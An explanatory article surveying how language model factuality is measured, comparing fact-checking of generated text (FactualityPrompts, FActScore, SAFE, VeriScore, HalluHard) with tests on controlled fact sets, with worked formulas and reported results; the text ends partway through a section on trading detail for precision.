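# Measuring the factuality of language models by fact-checking what they write and by testing them on controlled sets of facts

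## What factuality evaluation measures, and the two choices behind every test

Factuality evaluation measures how often a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, states facts correctly. Researchers do it in two main ways. They can let the model write, split its text into separate claims and check each claim against evidence. Or they can choose a set of facts in advance and test whether the model assigns the true version of each fact a higher probability than false versions, or gives the true version when asked a question. Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues (2023) called these two approaches complementary in *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models*.

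### How a language model writes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for". In a simplified vocabulary of four words, "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and computes new probabilities for the next one. It writes a whole biography this way, and every token depends on the ones before it.

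Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which produces generic and repetitive text. Most systems therefore sample, drawing the next token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" in the example rises to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95, which is nearly greedy decoding.

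The choice of decoding method affects how many facts a model gets right. Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, had a model with 530 billion parameters continue factually correct prompts. Under greedy decoding, 20.9 percent of the named entities in its text (people, places, dates and the like) did not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article. Under a common form of sampling, the figure was 33.3 percent. However, the text from greedy decoding was far more repetitive and had very little variety. A factuality score therefore describes a model used with a particular decoding method.

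Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, adjusts the model to give a high probability to whatever token comes next in an enormous body of text. The model learns many facts this way, because giving a high probability to "Virginia Woolf" helps it predict the end of "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is". But as Jurafsky and Martin point out, the training algorithms cannot enforce that the output is correct. When the training text offers no usable pattern, the model still produces fluent text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

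### Factuality and faithfulness

Factuality is the agreement of a model's statements with facts about the world, as a trusted source records them. Lee and colleagues used Wikipedia because the hardest part of the evaluation was finding the relevant knowledge among everything there is to know. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) went further in *FACTSCORE*, arguing that the truth of a statement should depend on a source that end users consider reliable. They therefore labeled claims "supported" or "not supported" rather than "true" or "false". Relying on a chosen source makes evaluation feasible, but an evaluator who follows the rule strictly will mark a true claim as an error if the source omits it and accept a false claim if the source repeats it.

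Faithfulness is agreement with a document supplied to the model, such as an article to summarise. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an article stating that the US drug regulator, the FDA, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary saying that the FDA rejected the vaccine is unfaithful to the article and also false. If the article had given the wrong year, a summary that repeated it would have been faithful but would have scored lower on a factuality test.

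Researchers use the word "hallucination" on both sides of this distinction and do not agree on its meaning. Kalai and colleagues use it for plausible falsehoods in general. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) divides hallucinations into factuality errors and faithfulness errors. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, object to such usage and reserve the word for text that conflicts with the model's input or its training data. In their example, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is asked late in 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics and answers "Tokyo". The answer is wrong, since the Paris games had taken place by then, but it agrees with the training data, so they count it as a factual error and not a hallucination. Conversely, a model that is given a document placing the 2024 games in Cape Town, and answers "Paris" when asked what the document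 says, has stated a true fact but failed the task. A factuality test scores the Tokyo answer as an error, whatever the reason for it.

### Why open-ended text is hard to score

Open-ended generation is text that a model writes freely from a prompt, with no fixed answer to match. A question about the capital of France has one answer to compare with, but a request for a biography has many good responses, which may have hardly a sentence in common. Lee and colleagues name this lack of reference texts as a basic difficulty. An evaluator has to find evidence for whatever the model wrote, and some of the text, such as their example "I like eating apples!", contains nothing to check.

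The other difficulty is that true and false claims appear together. Min and colleagues, who developed the fact-checking score FActScore, had people break biographies written by ChatGPT into separate pieces of information. The average biography contained about 35 pieces, and 40 percent of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. A single verdict on the whole text, or even on a sentence, loses most of this detail. If one error is enough to fail a text, a biography with two thirds of its claims right gets the same zero as one with a tenth right.

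### Who picks the facts, and what the model has to do

Every factuality test involves two choices, whether or not its designers discuss them. The first is how the facts are selected. Either the evaluator lists them beforehand, or the model's output determines them by what it includes and leaves out. The second is the model's task, which can be writing text or ranking existing statements. In ranking, the model only assigns probabilities to the statements, and the evaluator compares them. The main methods combine these choices as follows.

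| | The model writes | The model ranks given statements |
|---|---|---|
| **The model picks the facts** | Fact-checking evaluation | |
| **The evaluator picks the facts** | Short-answer tests | Contrastive tests |

Three kinds of evaluation could test the fact that *A Room of One's Own* appeared in 1929. A fact-checking evaluation might prompt the model for a biography of Virginia Woolf, which tests the date only if the model mentions it. A short-answer test prompts the model for the year of publication and grades the reply. A contrastive test gives the model two or more finished sentences, one with 1929 and the others with wrong years, and records which sentence the model gives the highest probability. The empty cell would hold tests of whether a model can tell its own true claims from its false ones. Such tests would be useful, but they would not measure how often the model states facts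 correctly.

Letting the model choose which facts to state is useful because the evaluator scores the kind of text a user would read, but it gives the evaluator little control over which facts are tested. Muhlgay and colleagues object that models tend to write about common, high-probability facts, so the score over-represents these and barely reflects rarer ones. Two models can also be scored on different facts, which makes them harder to compare. Fixing the list of facts in advance solves both problems. However, the same researchers observe that sets of questions test each fact in isolation, and so give only indirect evidence about what a model does in open-ended writing. Their own benchmark, FACTOR, is a contrastive test that restores some context by placing each sentence after the passage that precedes it in the original document.

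The choice between writing and ranking looks more technical, but it may matter just as much. Ranking is cheap, since the evaluator reads off probabilities and needs nobody to grade an answer. The doubt is whether it measures the same thing. Kalai and colleagues prove a relation between the two tasks that helps here. They use a model's own probabilities to sort strings into valid ones and errors, on a test set that is half valid strings and half randomly chosen errors, and they count a string as valid if its probability exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then

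err ≥ 2 · err_sort − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model writes an error, err_sort is the share of strings that the sorting gets wrong, |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous strings, and δ is a measure of miscalibration that the researchers expect to be small after pretraining. For birthdays there are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so |V|/|E| is tiny. If the sorting gets a quarter of the strings wrong, the model will write falsehoods at least about half the time.

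The bound implies that a model that sorts true statements from false ones badly will write many false statements, but not that a model that sorts them well will write few. Suppose a model gives a person's true birthday a probability of 0.04 and spreads the remaining 0.96 evenly over the other 364 dates, at about 0.0026 each. It will easily pick the true date over three false ones, but if it writes the date by plain sampling, it will be wrong 96 times in 100. Greedy decoding would give the right date every time. The theorem does not carry over directly to contrastive tests, because they compare statements with each other instead of with a fixed threshold, but the birthday example shows that a model can pass them and still write mostly false dates when sampled. How closely real models match this example is an empirical question.

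### Perplexity as a stand-in

Before 2023, researchers who wanted a measure that was easy to compute often settled for perplexity. Perplexity is the inverse of the probability that a model gives to a test text, adjusted for length. For a text of n tokens it is P(text)^(−1/n), which equals the exponential of the negative mean log-probability per token. A lower perplexity means the model predicted the text better, and a perplexity of 7 corresponds roughly to an even choice among seven tokens at every step.

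Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, but a model that predicts an encyclopedia well may still get facts wrong. Perplexity averages over every token, and most tokens in an article have to do with grammar, phrasing and style. It also doesn't compare true statements with false ones. Muhlgay and colleagues found that GPT-J 6B had a slightly lower (better) perplexity on Wikipedia text than the much larger OPT-66B, 7.4 against 7.6, yet when annotators checked passages the two models had written, OPT-66B got the facts in question right more often. Comparing perplexities between models also requires care, because the number depends on how each model splits text into tokens. *Misinformation Has High Perplexity* (2020) proposed using perplexity for a different purpose, to help detect whether a particular claim is false, provided that the model first receives relevant evidence.

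Later work has strengthened the case. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) shows that perplexity depends on a model's confidence as well as its correctness. In the paper's simplified setting, a model answers yes-or-no questions, is right with frequency a and always puts probability c on its answer, so its log-perplexity is −a log c − (1 − a) log(1 − c). Lower is better, so a model that is right 80 percent of the time at 99 percent confidence (0.93) scores worse than one that is right only 70 percent of the time at 70 percent confidence (0.61).

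In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found a mismatch of this sort in long generated text. They fine-tuned versions of GPT-J 6B on Wikipedia articles, some normally and some with differential privacy, a technique that adds noise during training to limit the influence of any single example. On science topics, a version with a fairly loose privacy setting often had lower perplexity than its counterpart trained without privacy on the same articles, but its average FActScore was 53.6 percent, compared with 56.1 percent for the counterpart. The difference is small but statistically significant, and choosing the model with lower perplexity would often have meant choosing the one that was less factual on average.

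### The claim that the two approaches are complementary

In their discussion section, Muhlgay and colleagues compare FACTOR with the work of Lee and colleagues and of Min and colleagues, who fact-check what a model generates. Because FACTOR tests a controlled set of facts, they write, the approaches are complementary and together give "a more holistic assessment" of factuality. They offer this as a view about the design of the methods. Their annotators judged only one preselected fact per generated passage, so the paper contains no full fact-checking evaluation of the same models to compare with the FACTOR scores.

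The claim holds only if each approach finds real errors that the other misses. There is reason to expect this, because a controlled set can include obscure facts that a model seldom brings up by itself, and fact-checking covers errors that arise as the model writes. Min and colleagues found that precision falls towards the end of a biography, perhaps because earlier mistakes lead to later ones, and concluded that testing short answers alone may not be adequate.

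Using both approaches is also worthwhile only if they provide different information. If they always ranked models in the same order and revealed the same weaknesses, an evaluator could run only the cheaper test. But a faulty grader or a badly built set of false sentences would also make the results disagree, so disagreement is evidence that both approaches are needed only when the errors each one reports hold up under an independent check.

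## Fact-checking what a model writes

Most fact-checking methods published since 2023 split a model's answer into atomic claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information. The evaluator looks for evidence on every claim, gives each one a verdict and combines the verdicts into a score. The methods differ in where they get evidence and which claims they count.

### FactualityPrompts

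In 2022, Lee and colleagues used a simpler procedure that does not split the text into claims. Their test set, FactualityPrompts, has about 16,000 opening sentences for a model to continue. Some are true, such as a statement that shortness of breath is a symptom of lung cancer, and others are false, such as a statement that drinking too much alcohol can prevent cancer. The set includes false openings because people sometimes give models inaccurate text. A filter removes continuations that contain nothing to check, and the evaluator compares the rest with Wikipedia in two ways.

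The named-entity error, which they also used to compare decoding methods, is the share of named entities missing from the relevant Wikipedia article. A partial match is enough, so "Obama" is not counted as missing if the article has "Barack Hussein Obama II". The entailment ratio is the share of continuations that follow from statements in Wikipedia. A program finds the Wikipedia sentences most similar to each continuation, and a language model trained to recognise logical consequence decides whether the continuation follows from them. A continuation that Wikipedia neither confirms nor contradicts does not count as factual.

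Larger models did better on both measures. When the researchers sampled from the models, the named-entity error fell from 63.7 percent for a model with 126 million parameters to 33.3 percent for the model with 530 billion, and the entailment ratio rose from 0.9 to 11.8 percent. Two thirds of the largest model's named entities therefore appeared in the right article, but only about one continuation in eight passed the stricter entailment test. False prompts led to more errors, raising the largest model's named-entity error to 40.5 percent.

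Lee and colleagues had people fact-check 200 continuations to see whether the measures agreed with human judgment. One researcher spent a long time on each text, and their labels correlated strongly with the entailment ratio (0.81) and the named-entity error (−0.77). The correlations dropped to 0.47 and −0.46 when the labels were decided by majority vote between that researcher and two crowd workers. Fact-checking is slow and difficult, and a metric can look much better or worse depending on who provides the labels.

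The named-entity error also doesn't account for what the text says about the names. If a model wrote that Virginia Woolf was married to Vanessa Bell, who was her sister, the sentence would not count as an error because Woolf's article mentions both women.

### FActScore, from a biography to a score

Min and colleagues made the single claim the unit of evaluation. FActScore is the average share of a model's claims that a chosen source supports. For a response y with a list of atomic claims A_y, and a knowledge source C, the score of the response is

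f(y) = (1/|A_y|) · Σ_{a ∈ A_y} 1[a is supported by C]

where the term in the sum is 1 if the source supports the claim and 0 if it does not. The score of a model M over a set of prompts X is

FActScore(M) = E_{x ∈ X}[f(M_x) | M_x responds]

M_x is the model's response to prompt x, and E is the average. The condition after the vertical bar limits the average to prompts that the model answered, so a prompt has no effect on the score if the model declined to write the biography.

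In one example from the study, a model was asked for a biography of the performer Ylona Garcia and wrote a sentence listing television shows she had appeared in. The annotators checked the sentence's eight claims against Wikipedia.

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Garcia has been on several television programmes | Supported |
| Garcia took part in *ASAP* | Supported |
| The letters *ASAP* are short for *All-Star Sunday Afternoon Party* | Supported |
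| *ASAP* is a television programme | Supported |
| Garcia took part in *Wansapanataym Presents: Annika PINTAsera* | Not supported |
| *Wansapanataym Presents: Annika PINTAsera* is a television programme | Irrelevant |
| Garcia took part in *Maalaala Mo Kaya* | Not supported |
| *Maalaala Mo Kaya* is a television programme | Irrelevant |

If this sentence were the whole biography, it would score 4/8, or 50 percent. Suppose the model's biography of another person scored 90 percent, and it declined to write about a third person. Its FActScore would be 70 percent, the average for the two biographies it wrote. Counting the refusal as a zero would lower the average to 47 percent.

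The annotators use "irrelevant" for claims that add detail to an unsupported claim, as in the table, and for claims that have nothing to do with the prompt, as when a model asked about John Estes described the actor William Estes. The published totals imply that irrelevant claims stay in the denominator and so lower the score as much as unsupported ones. If irrelevant claims were left out, the sentence about Garcia would score 4/6, or 67 percent.

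The formula rests on three assumptions. One is that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim. Min and colleagues chose biographies partly because they consist largely of specific, objective statements. Pairs of annotators checked a tenth of the data and agreed on 88 to 96 percent of the labels, depending on the model. About 70 percent of their disagreements involved debatable claims, such as the claim that Gerhard Fischer was an inventor. The title of his Wikipedia article calls him one, but Alexander Graham Bell had invented a metal detector decades before Fischer patented his.

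Another assumption is that every claim matters equally. In the example, the model gets as much credit for the claim that *ASAP* is a TV show as for the claim that Garcia appeared in it. An error about a minor award also lowers the score as much as an error about what the person was famous for.

The last assumption is that pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap. Wikipedia meets this condition reasonably well but not perfectly. For example, it listed the start of Tim Fischer's term as Australian ambassador to the Holy See as 2008 in one place and 2009 in another.

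The source may also be incomplete. The researchers took 30 claims by ChatGPT about little-known people that Wikipedia did not support and searched the whole web for evidence. They found support for three, including one about a memoir by Hibo Wardere that her Wikipedia article did not mention. The true rate is uncertain because the sample is so small, but the result suggests that checking against Wikipedia alone slightly understates models' accuracy on obscure subjects.

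### The human study of 2023

Min and colleagues applied the method to 183 people who had Wikipedia pages, spread evenly over five levels of fame and four regions of the world. They gave each model the prompt "Tell me a bio of" followed by the person's name. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, first split each biography into claims. Human annotators then corrected the splits, dividing 18 percent of the claims further and merging 34 percent. A separate group, hired for their experience in fact-checking, judged the claims. The work cost about $4 per biography.

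The models were InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, a commercial system that combines a language model with a search engine. The verdicts in the table are percentages. They add up to roughly 100 when combined with the percentage of abstentions, when the model declined to answer.

| System | FActScore | Supported | Not supported | Irrelevant | Abstained | Claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
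| InstructGPT | **42.5** | 42.3 | 43.2 | 14.0 | 0.5 | 26.3 |
| ChatGPT | **58.3** | 50.0 | 27.5 | 8.3 | 14.2 | 34.7 |
| PerplexityAI | **71.5** | 64.9 | 11.1 | 14.8 | 9.3 | 40.8 |

The scores change noticeably depending on how abstentions and irrelevant claims are counted. ChatGPT's lead over InstructGPT is about 16 points, but it would shrink to 8 if each refusal counted as a zero. PerplexityAI's score would rise to around 85 percent if irrelevant claims were excluded, many of which it had copied from search results about something else. The ranking of the three systems stays the same in each case.

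All three did worse on less famous people. The researchers measured fame by how often a person's name occurred in Wikipedia or how many views their page had, whichever was higher. ChatGPT's score fell from 80 percent for the best-known people to 16 percent for the most obscure. PerplexityAI's precision on single claims also fell by half, even though it had access to a search engine. This was unexpected, because earlier studies with short questions had found that retrieving documents kept a model's accuracy steady on rare subjects. Free writing may therefore have revealed a weakness that short answers had not, although the earlier studies tested different systems.

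Min and colleagues give two possible reasons why precision falls towards the end of a biography. Facts that usually come early, such as nationality and profession, are more common in the training data, and mistakes early in a text can cause more mistakes later. Only the second reason supports their conclusion that short answers alone may not be an adequate test. If the later facts are merely rarer, short questions about rare facts would reveal the same weakness. They do not separate the two effects.

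PerplexityAI could have scored close to 100 percent by copying the right Wikipedia page, so the researchers examined 30 of its unsupported claims. In 13 cases, a single sentence in Wikipedia contradicted the claim. In seven, the claim appeared nowhere on the page, which would probably have mentioned it if it were true, such as a role in a well-known film. Five were subjective statements, often copied from Wikipedia without being marked as someone's opinion, and three were annotators' mistakes. The system's citations did not indicate whether a sentence was accurate, since 36.0 percent of supported sentences and 37.6 percent of unsupported ones had a citation.

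### Replacing the human checkers

Checking a new model by hand costs $4 per biography, which soon becomes expensive, so Min and colleagues built an automatic estimator. InstructGPT splits the text into claims, and a search program retrieves five passages for each claim from the person's Wikipedia page. A language model then uses the passages to label the claim true or false. One version adds a second test, which hides each token of the claim in turn and estimates the hidden token's probability from a body of text. This version counts a claim as true only if it passes both tests.

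Retrieval was essential for accurate scoring. When ChatGPT judged claims from memory, it gave its own biographies a score of 90.1 percent, far above the 58.3 percent that human judges gave them. Several versions of the estimator that used a small open model accepted the false claim that the architect Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, probably because of a stereotype about his name, even though the Wikipedia passage describes him as Canadian. The extra test with hidden tokens caught this error.

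Min and colleagues report an error of less than 2 percentage points in the overall score, but no single version of their estimator was that accurate for all three systems. The version with both tests, which used the small open model Inst-LLaMA, was off by 1.4 points for InstructGPT and 0.4 for ChatGPT, but by 9.9 for PerplexityAI. A version in which ChatGPT judged the claims with retrieved passages was off by only 0.8 points for PerplexityAI, but by 5.1 for InstructGPT and 6.8 for ChatGPT. An evaluator with a new model and no human labels cannot tell which version will be closer. Both versions ranked the three systems correctly, and Min and colleagues recommend running both.

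The estimator is less reliable on single claims. The researchers measured how well it found unsupported claims using an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged claims that were really unsupported) and recall (the share of unsupported claims that it flagged). When ChatGPT judged the claims using retrieved passages, the F1 score was 87.5 for InstructGPT's biographies, 80.2 for ChatGPT's and 65.8 for PerplexityAI's. The overall score can still be accurate because opposite errors cancel out. Suppose 60 of 100 claims have support, and the estimator wrongly rejects 10 of these and wrongly accepts 10 of the others. Its estimate is still 60 percent, although 20 of its verdicts are wrong. Such an estimator would be adequate for comparing models but poor at identifying which sentences a reader should distrust.

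Automation made much larger comparisons possible. Min and colleagues scored 6,500 biographies written by 12 models and by people, a job that would have cost about $26,000 by hand. The human-written biographies were clearly the most accurate. Within a family of models, larger versions were more accurate than smaller ones.

FActScore measures factual precision, the share of claims that are right, and doesn't account for how much a model tells the reader. In the same comparison, GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar scores, but GPT-4 declined to answer less often and made about 61 claims per biography to ChatGPT's 37. Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, two open models of the same size, both scored around 40 percent, although Vicuna made 46 claims per biography and Alpaca 17. In one of the researchers' examples, a biography of Mary I of England has high precision but never explains how she returned to the line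 of succession and became queen. The researchers advised reporting the abstention rate and the number of claims alongside the score.

### Web evidence and credit for detail

FActScore covers only biographies and does not account for the length of an answer. Jerry Wei and colleagues addressed both problems in *Long-Form Factuality in Large Language Models* (2024). Their prompt set, LongFact, calls for long answers on 38 topics. Wikipedia does not cover all of these topics well, so they also built SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), a checker that uses Google Search.

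SAFE splits an answer into claims and rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "he" with a name. It leaves out claims irrelevant to the prompt. For each remaining claim, a language model writes a search query, reads the short extracts that Google returns and uses them to write the next query. After five searches, the model labels the claim as supported or not supported by the results. A claim about an obscure memoir that Wikipedia omits can pass this test if the search finds a bookseller's page.

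To reward detail, Wei and colleagues combined precision with a form of recall. Full factual recall would be the share of the facts a text should contain that it states correctly, but nobody has a complete list of what a good answer on an open topic should include. They replaced the list with a target number of supported claims, K. If an answer has S supported and N unsupported claims, then

precision = S/(S + N)

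recall at K = min(S/K, 1)

F1@K = 2 · precision · recall at K / (precision + recall at K)

and the score is 0 if S is 0. Additional supported claims raise recall until the answer reaches K of them. Beyond that point more length brings no further credit, while any unsupported claims still reduce precision.

At a precision of 40 percent, about 7 of Alpaca's 17 claims and 18 of Vicuna's 46 are supported. If K is 64, their F1@K scores are roughly 0.17 and 0.33, so Vicuna scores about twice as high despite equal precision. The choice of K reflects how much detail the evaluator thinks a reader wants. If K were 5, both models would have full recall and the same score again. The formula also counts all supported claims equally, so a biography of Mary I could reach full recall with details of her childhood and still leave out how she became queen.

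### Claims that nobody can check

Biographies consist mostly of facts, but answers to other prompts may include advice, opinions or fiction. A checker that splits every sentence into claims will search for evidence on statements such as "this is a difficult decision" and count them as errors when it finds none. Song, Kim and Iyyer introduced VeriScore in 2024 to deal with this problem. It extracts only verifiable claims, meaning statements about events or states of affairs that evidence could confirm. The extraction model also receives the neighbouring sentences, which helps it work out what each claim refers to. Like SAFE, VeriScore then checks the claims with web searches.

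An evaluator may lack the evidence to judge even a verifiable claim. FActScore's "not supported" label covers both claims that the source contradicts and claims that it does not mention. VERIFY, the checker that Fatahi Bayat and colleagues published with their benchmark FactBench in 2024, adds an "undecidable" label for claims with insufficient web evidence. An answer with six supported claims, two contradicted claims and two without clear evidence has a precision of 60 percent if missing evidence counts as an error and 75 percent if the evaluator leaves those last two claims out. Neither figure is clearly right, since some claims lack evidence because they are obscure and others because the model invented them.

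FactBench also changed the prompts, which Fatahi Bayat and colleagues selected from records of real conversations between people and chatbots, looking for requests that models tend to answer falsely. The results are more informative about ordinary use than those from a set of biographies, but real requests are messier and leave more room for dispute over what counts as a fact.

The remaining errors of these checkers come largely from the search for evidence. When Min and colleagues examined 30 wrong verdicts from their ChatGPT-based estimator, 70 percent involved passages with no direct evidence on the claim, and another 17 percent involved passages that distracted the judge. In 7 percent, the claim could not be understood without the text around it. Designs from 2026 such as EAVer, TriQua and ElementCheck try to address such problems by using an agent, a model that plans its own searches,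 to verify claims, or by keeping more of each claim's context.

### HalluHard and the models of 2026

By 2025, some of the earlier tests had become too easy for the best models. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) report in *HalluHard* that OpenAI's GPT-5 models got only around 1 percent of their claims wrong on LongFact, even without web access. They attribute the low error rate to LongFact's topics, which the web tends to cover extensively. Their benchmark has 950 opening questions on legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Half of the research questions come from papers with between 5 and 30 citations, to include knowledge that rarely appears in training data.

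Each question begins a conversation in which another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, one at a time, so the model being tested gives three answers. Outside programming, the model must cite a source for its factual claims. Fan and colleagues can then check whether the source exists and whether it supports what the model attributes to it. They count a claim as a hallucination if either check fails. In one of their examples, a model correctly cites the paper behind SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but wrongly says the questions cover time-sensitive knowledge. The paper requires answers that do not change over time.

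A checker that sees only the short extracts from a search engine can easily miss such an error, since the relevant passage may be deep inside a PDF. The HalluHard judge therefore opens web pages and PDFs and selects up to about 1,500 words of relevant text. It also decides after each search whether it has enough evidence, and can search up to five times. The hallucination rate is

H = hallucinated claims / claims that the judge extracted and could verify

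The judge reads each programming answer as a whole, because a function that looks invented may be defined elsewhere in the answer. It marks the answer as a failure if it finds at least one made-up package, import or function call. The programming figures are therefore shares of answers, while the others are shares of claims.

To test the judge, two postgraduate students spent about ten hours checking more than 120 claims from ten answers about research papers. The judge agreed with their consensus on 97.0 percent of the references and 87.9 percent of the content, compared with 94.0 and 81.8 percent for SAFE. The students agreed with each other on 92.5 percent of the content verdicts, so the new judge comes fairly close to human consistency, at least in the one field they examined.

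Fan and colleagues tested the leading models of early 2026. The table lists some of the models' hallucination rates in percent.

| Model | Legal cases | Research questions | Medical guidelines | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with web search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
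| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0 | 84.1 | 85.9 | 31.7 | 61.9 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 55.7 | 88.6 | 88.1 | 74.6 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5-nano | 77.3 | 96.9 | 95.3 | 71.0 | 85.1 |

The benchmark counts a true statement as a hallucination if the cited source does not contain it, so these rates do not mean that 30 to 85 percent of what the models wrote was false. It measures whether a model can back up detailed claims on difficult subjects, which is a stricter requirement than factual precision. This stricter requirement, the more obscure topics and the closer reading of sources help explain why the rates are so far above the 1 percent on LongFact.

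Web search helped most with references. On research questions, it cut the share of Claude Opus 4.5's claims with a faulty reference from 38.6 to 7.0 percent, and the share with unsupported content from 83.9 to 29.5 percent. For GPT-5.2-thinking, search cut faulty references from 28.1 to 6.4 percent, but 51.6 percent of claims still had content that the source did not support. Finding the right paper is evidently easier than accurately reporting its contents. Fan and colleagues point out that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open directly from the links they found. Search did not help GPT-5.2-thinking on legal cases or Claude Opus 4.5 on programming, where the rates were slightly higher with search.

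The conversations also provide evidence on whether early mistakes cause later ones. In the fields that required citations, hallucination rates rose over the three answers, and 3 to 20 percent of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later. These repeated references show that some errors carry over, which the falling precision in FActScore's biographies could not establish. They may not explain the whole increase, since follow-up questions may be harder. In programming, the rate fell from one answer to the next, apparently because users' requests became narrower.

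Reasoning before answering had mixed effects. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4 percent without reasoning and 28.8 percent at the low reasoning setting. The medium setting was worse than the low one, at 33.5 percent, and the high setting was slightly better than the low one, at 25.7 percent. The model also cited more sources at higher settings, which gave it more chances to make errors. For Claude Opus 4.5, the setting made almost no difference.

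HalluHard has no equivalent of F1@K. Its judge checks at most five randomly chosen claims from each answer to limit costs, and Fan and colleagues argue that this also makes models that write different amounts comparable. Sampling does keep long answers from dominating the average, but a random sample has the same expected error rate as the full answer, so a model can still lower its rate by making only a few safe claims.

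In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions about obscure or invented subjects. The models often declined to answer when an artwork or paper did not exist, but tended to guess when it was real and little known. The researchers suspect that the models had just enough information about such subjects to prompt a guess. The models abstained far more often on these short questions than in their long answers, which suggests that a model may decline to answer a question about a single fact but include doubtful details when it writes at length.

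## What fact-checking scores miss and how stable they are

A fact-checking score covers only the claims a model makes, so Muhlgay and colleagues consider it biased towards well-known facts. Precision can change when a model writes about different things, even if its knowledge stays the same. The score also depends on how the evaluator splits the text into claims, which claims count and where the evidence comes from.

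### The model chooses which facts count

Suppose a subject has n facts. Let q_i be the share of a model's claims that concern fact i, and a_i the probability that the model gets this fact right when it writes about it. Its expected precision is

P = Σ q_i · a_i

The shares q_i add up to 1 and depend on the model. An evaluator with a controlled fact set replaces them with fixed weights v_i, often 1/n for each fact:

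A = Σ v_i · a_i

When a model's writing is fact-checked, the model can improve its score either by getting more facts right or by writing about easier facts. A controlled set fixes how much each fact counts, so the model can only improve its score by getting more facts right.

In an invented example, a subject has 20 common facts and 80 rare ones. A model knows 18 of the common facts and 16 of the rare ones, or 34 percent of the total, and gets the others wrong whenever it mentions them. It picks facts at random within each group. If it writes nine common facts for every rare one, its expected precision is 0.9 × 18/20 + 0.1 × 16/80, or 83 percent. If it writes equal numbers of each, its expected precision is 0.5 × 18/20 + 0.5 × 16/80, or 55 percent, even though it knows the same facts. If it could tell which facts it knew and wrote only those, it would score 100 percent.

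All of these figures are accurate. In the first case, a reader would find 83 percent of the model's claims correct, and a test that gives rare facts four fifths of the weight may not reflect what people want to know. But the 83 percent does not measure the model's knowledge or show that it knows more than a model that scored 55 percent.

An evaluator can reduce the problem by choosing prompts at several levels of rarity and reporting the number of claims. Min and colleagues did both, which is how they found that ChatGPT was much less accurate on obscure people. With prompts chosen this way, a model can avoid obscure people only by declining to answer, but the prompts do not determine which facts it includes. A model asked about a little-known footballer can give the player's nationality and position and leave out the clubs and dates. The number of claims does not show how hard the facts were.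 The evaluator could ask for the clubs and dates directly, but the test would then be close to a set of short questions.

### Longer answers and less certain facts

The length of an answer also affects which facts it contains. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people at five lengths. Precision was 94.5 percent at about 100 words, 92.2 percent at 200 and 90.5 percent at 500. For descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, it fell from 98.1 to 96.9 percent over the same range.

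They used their own checker, which searches Wikipedia for support for each claim and searches Google only if it finds none. On 786 claims from biographies, its verdicts matched those of human annotators 89.3 percent of the time, compared with 84.5 percent for SAFE and 70.0 percent for FActScore.

The researchers tested three explanations for the decline, one of which was that early errors lead to later ones. A claim was slightly more likely to be wrong if the claim just before it was wrong, with a correlation of about 0.1, but there was no clear relationship between claims further apart. The researchers also inserted errors into the opening sentences of biographies, for example by changing Harrison Ford's birth date from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943, and had the model continue. The rest of the text was 91.2 percent accurate after a falsified opening and 90.8 percent after the original one.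 This is good evidence against a general build-up of errors, although a slightly wrong birth date affects little else in a biography, and a false profession might cause more errors.

Another possible explanation was that models become less accurate when they have more preceding text to take into account. To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o write about a person's early life at various lengths and then write 200 words about the person's career. The career section was 92.5 percent accurate after about 100 words on early life and 92.3 percent accurate after about 400.

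The remaining explanation was that the model runs out of facts it has learned well. The researchers compared 400-word texts on one topic, such as early life or career, with texts that gave 200 words to each of two topics. Precision was 86.0 percent for texts on either early life or career alone and 88.3 percent for texts that covered both. The other pairs of topics showed similar gains, of up to 2.9 points. Precision was lower when the model had to write more about one topic, as this explanation predicts.

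These results weaken Min and colleagues' argument that short answers alone may not be an adequate test, because that argument relied on early mistakes causing later ones. However, Zhao and colleagues tested only one model, and Fan and colleagues found that models sometimes repeat an incorrect reference later in a conversation.

### Trading detail for precision

A model can raise its precision by leaving out the claims it is least sure about. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Factuality on Demand*, tried to let users control this, for example by requesting a biography in which at least 90 percent of the claims are correct.

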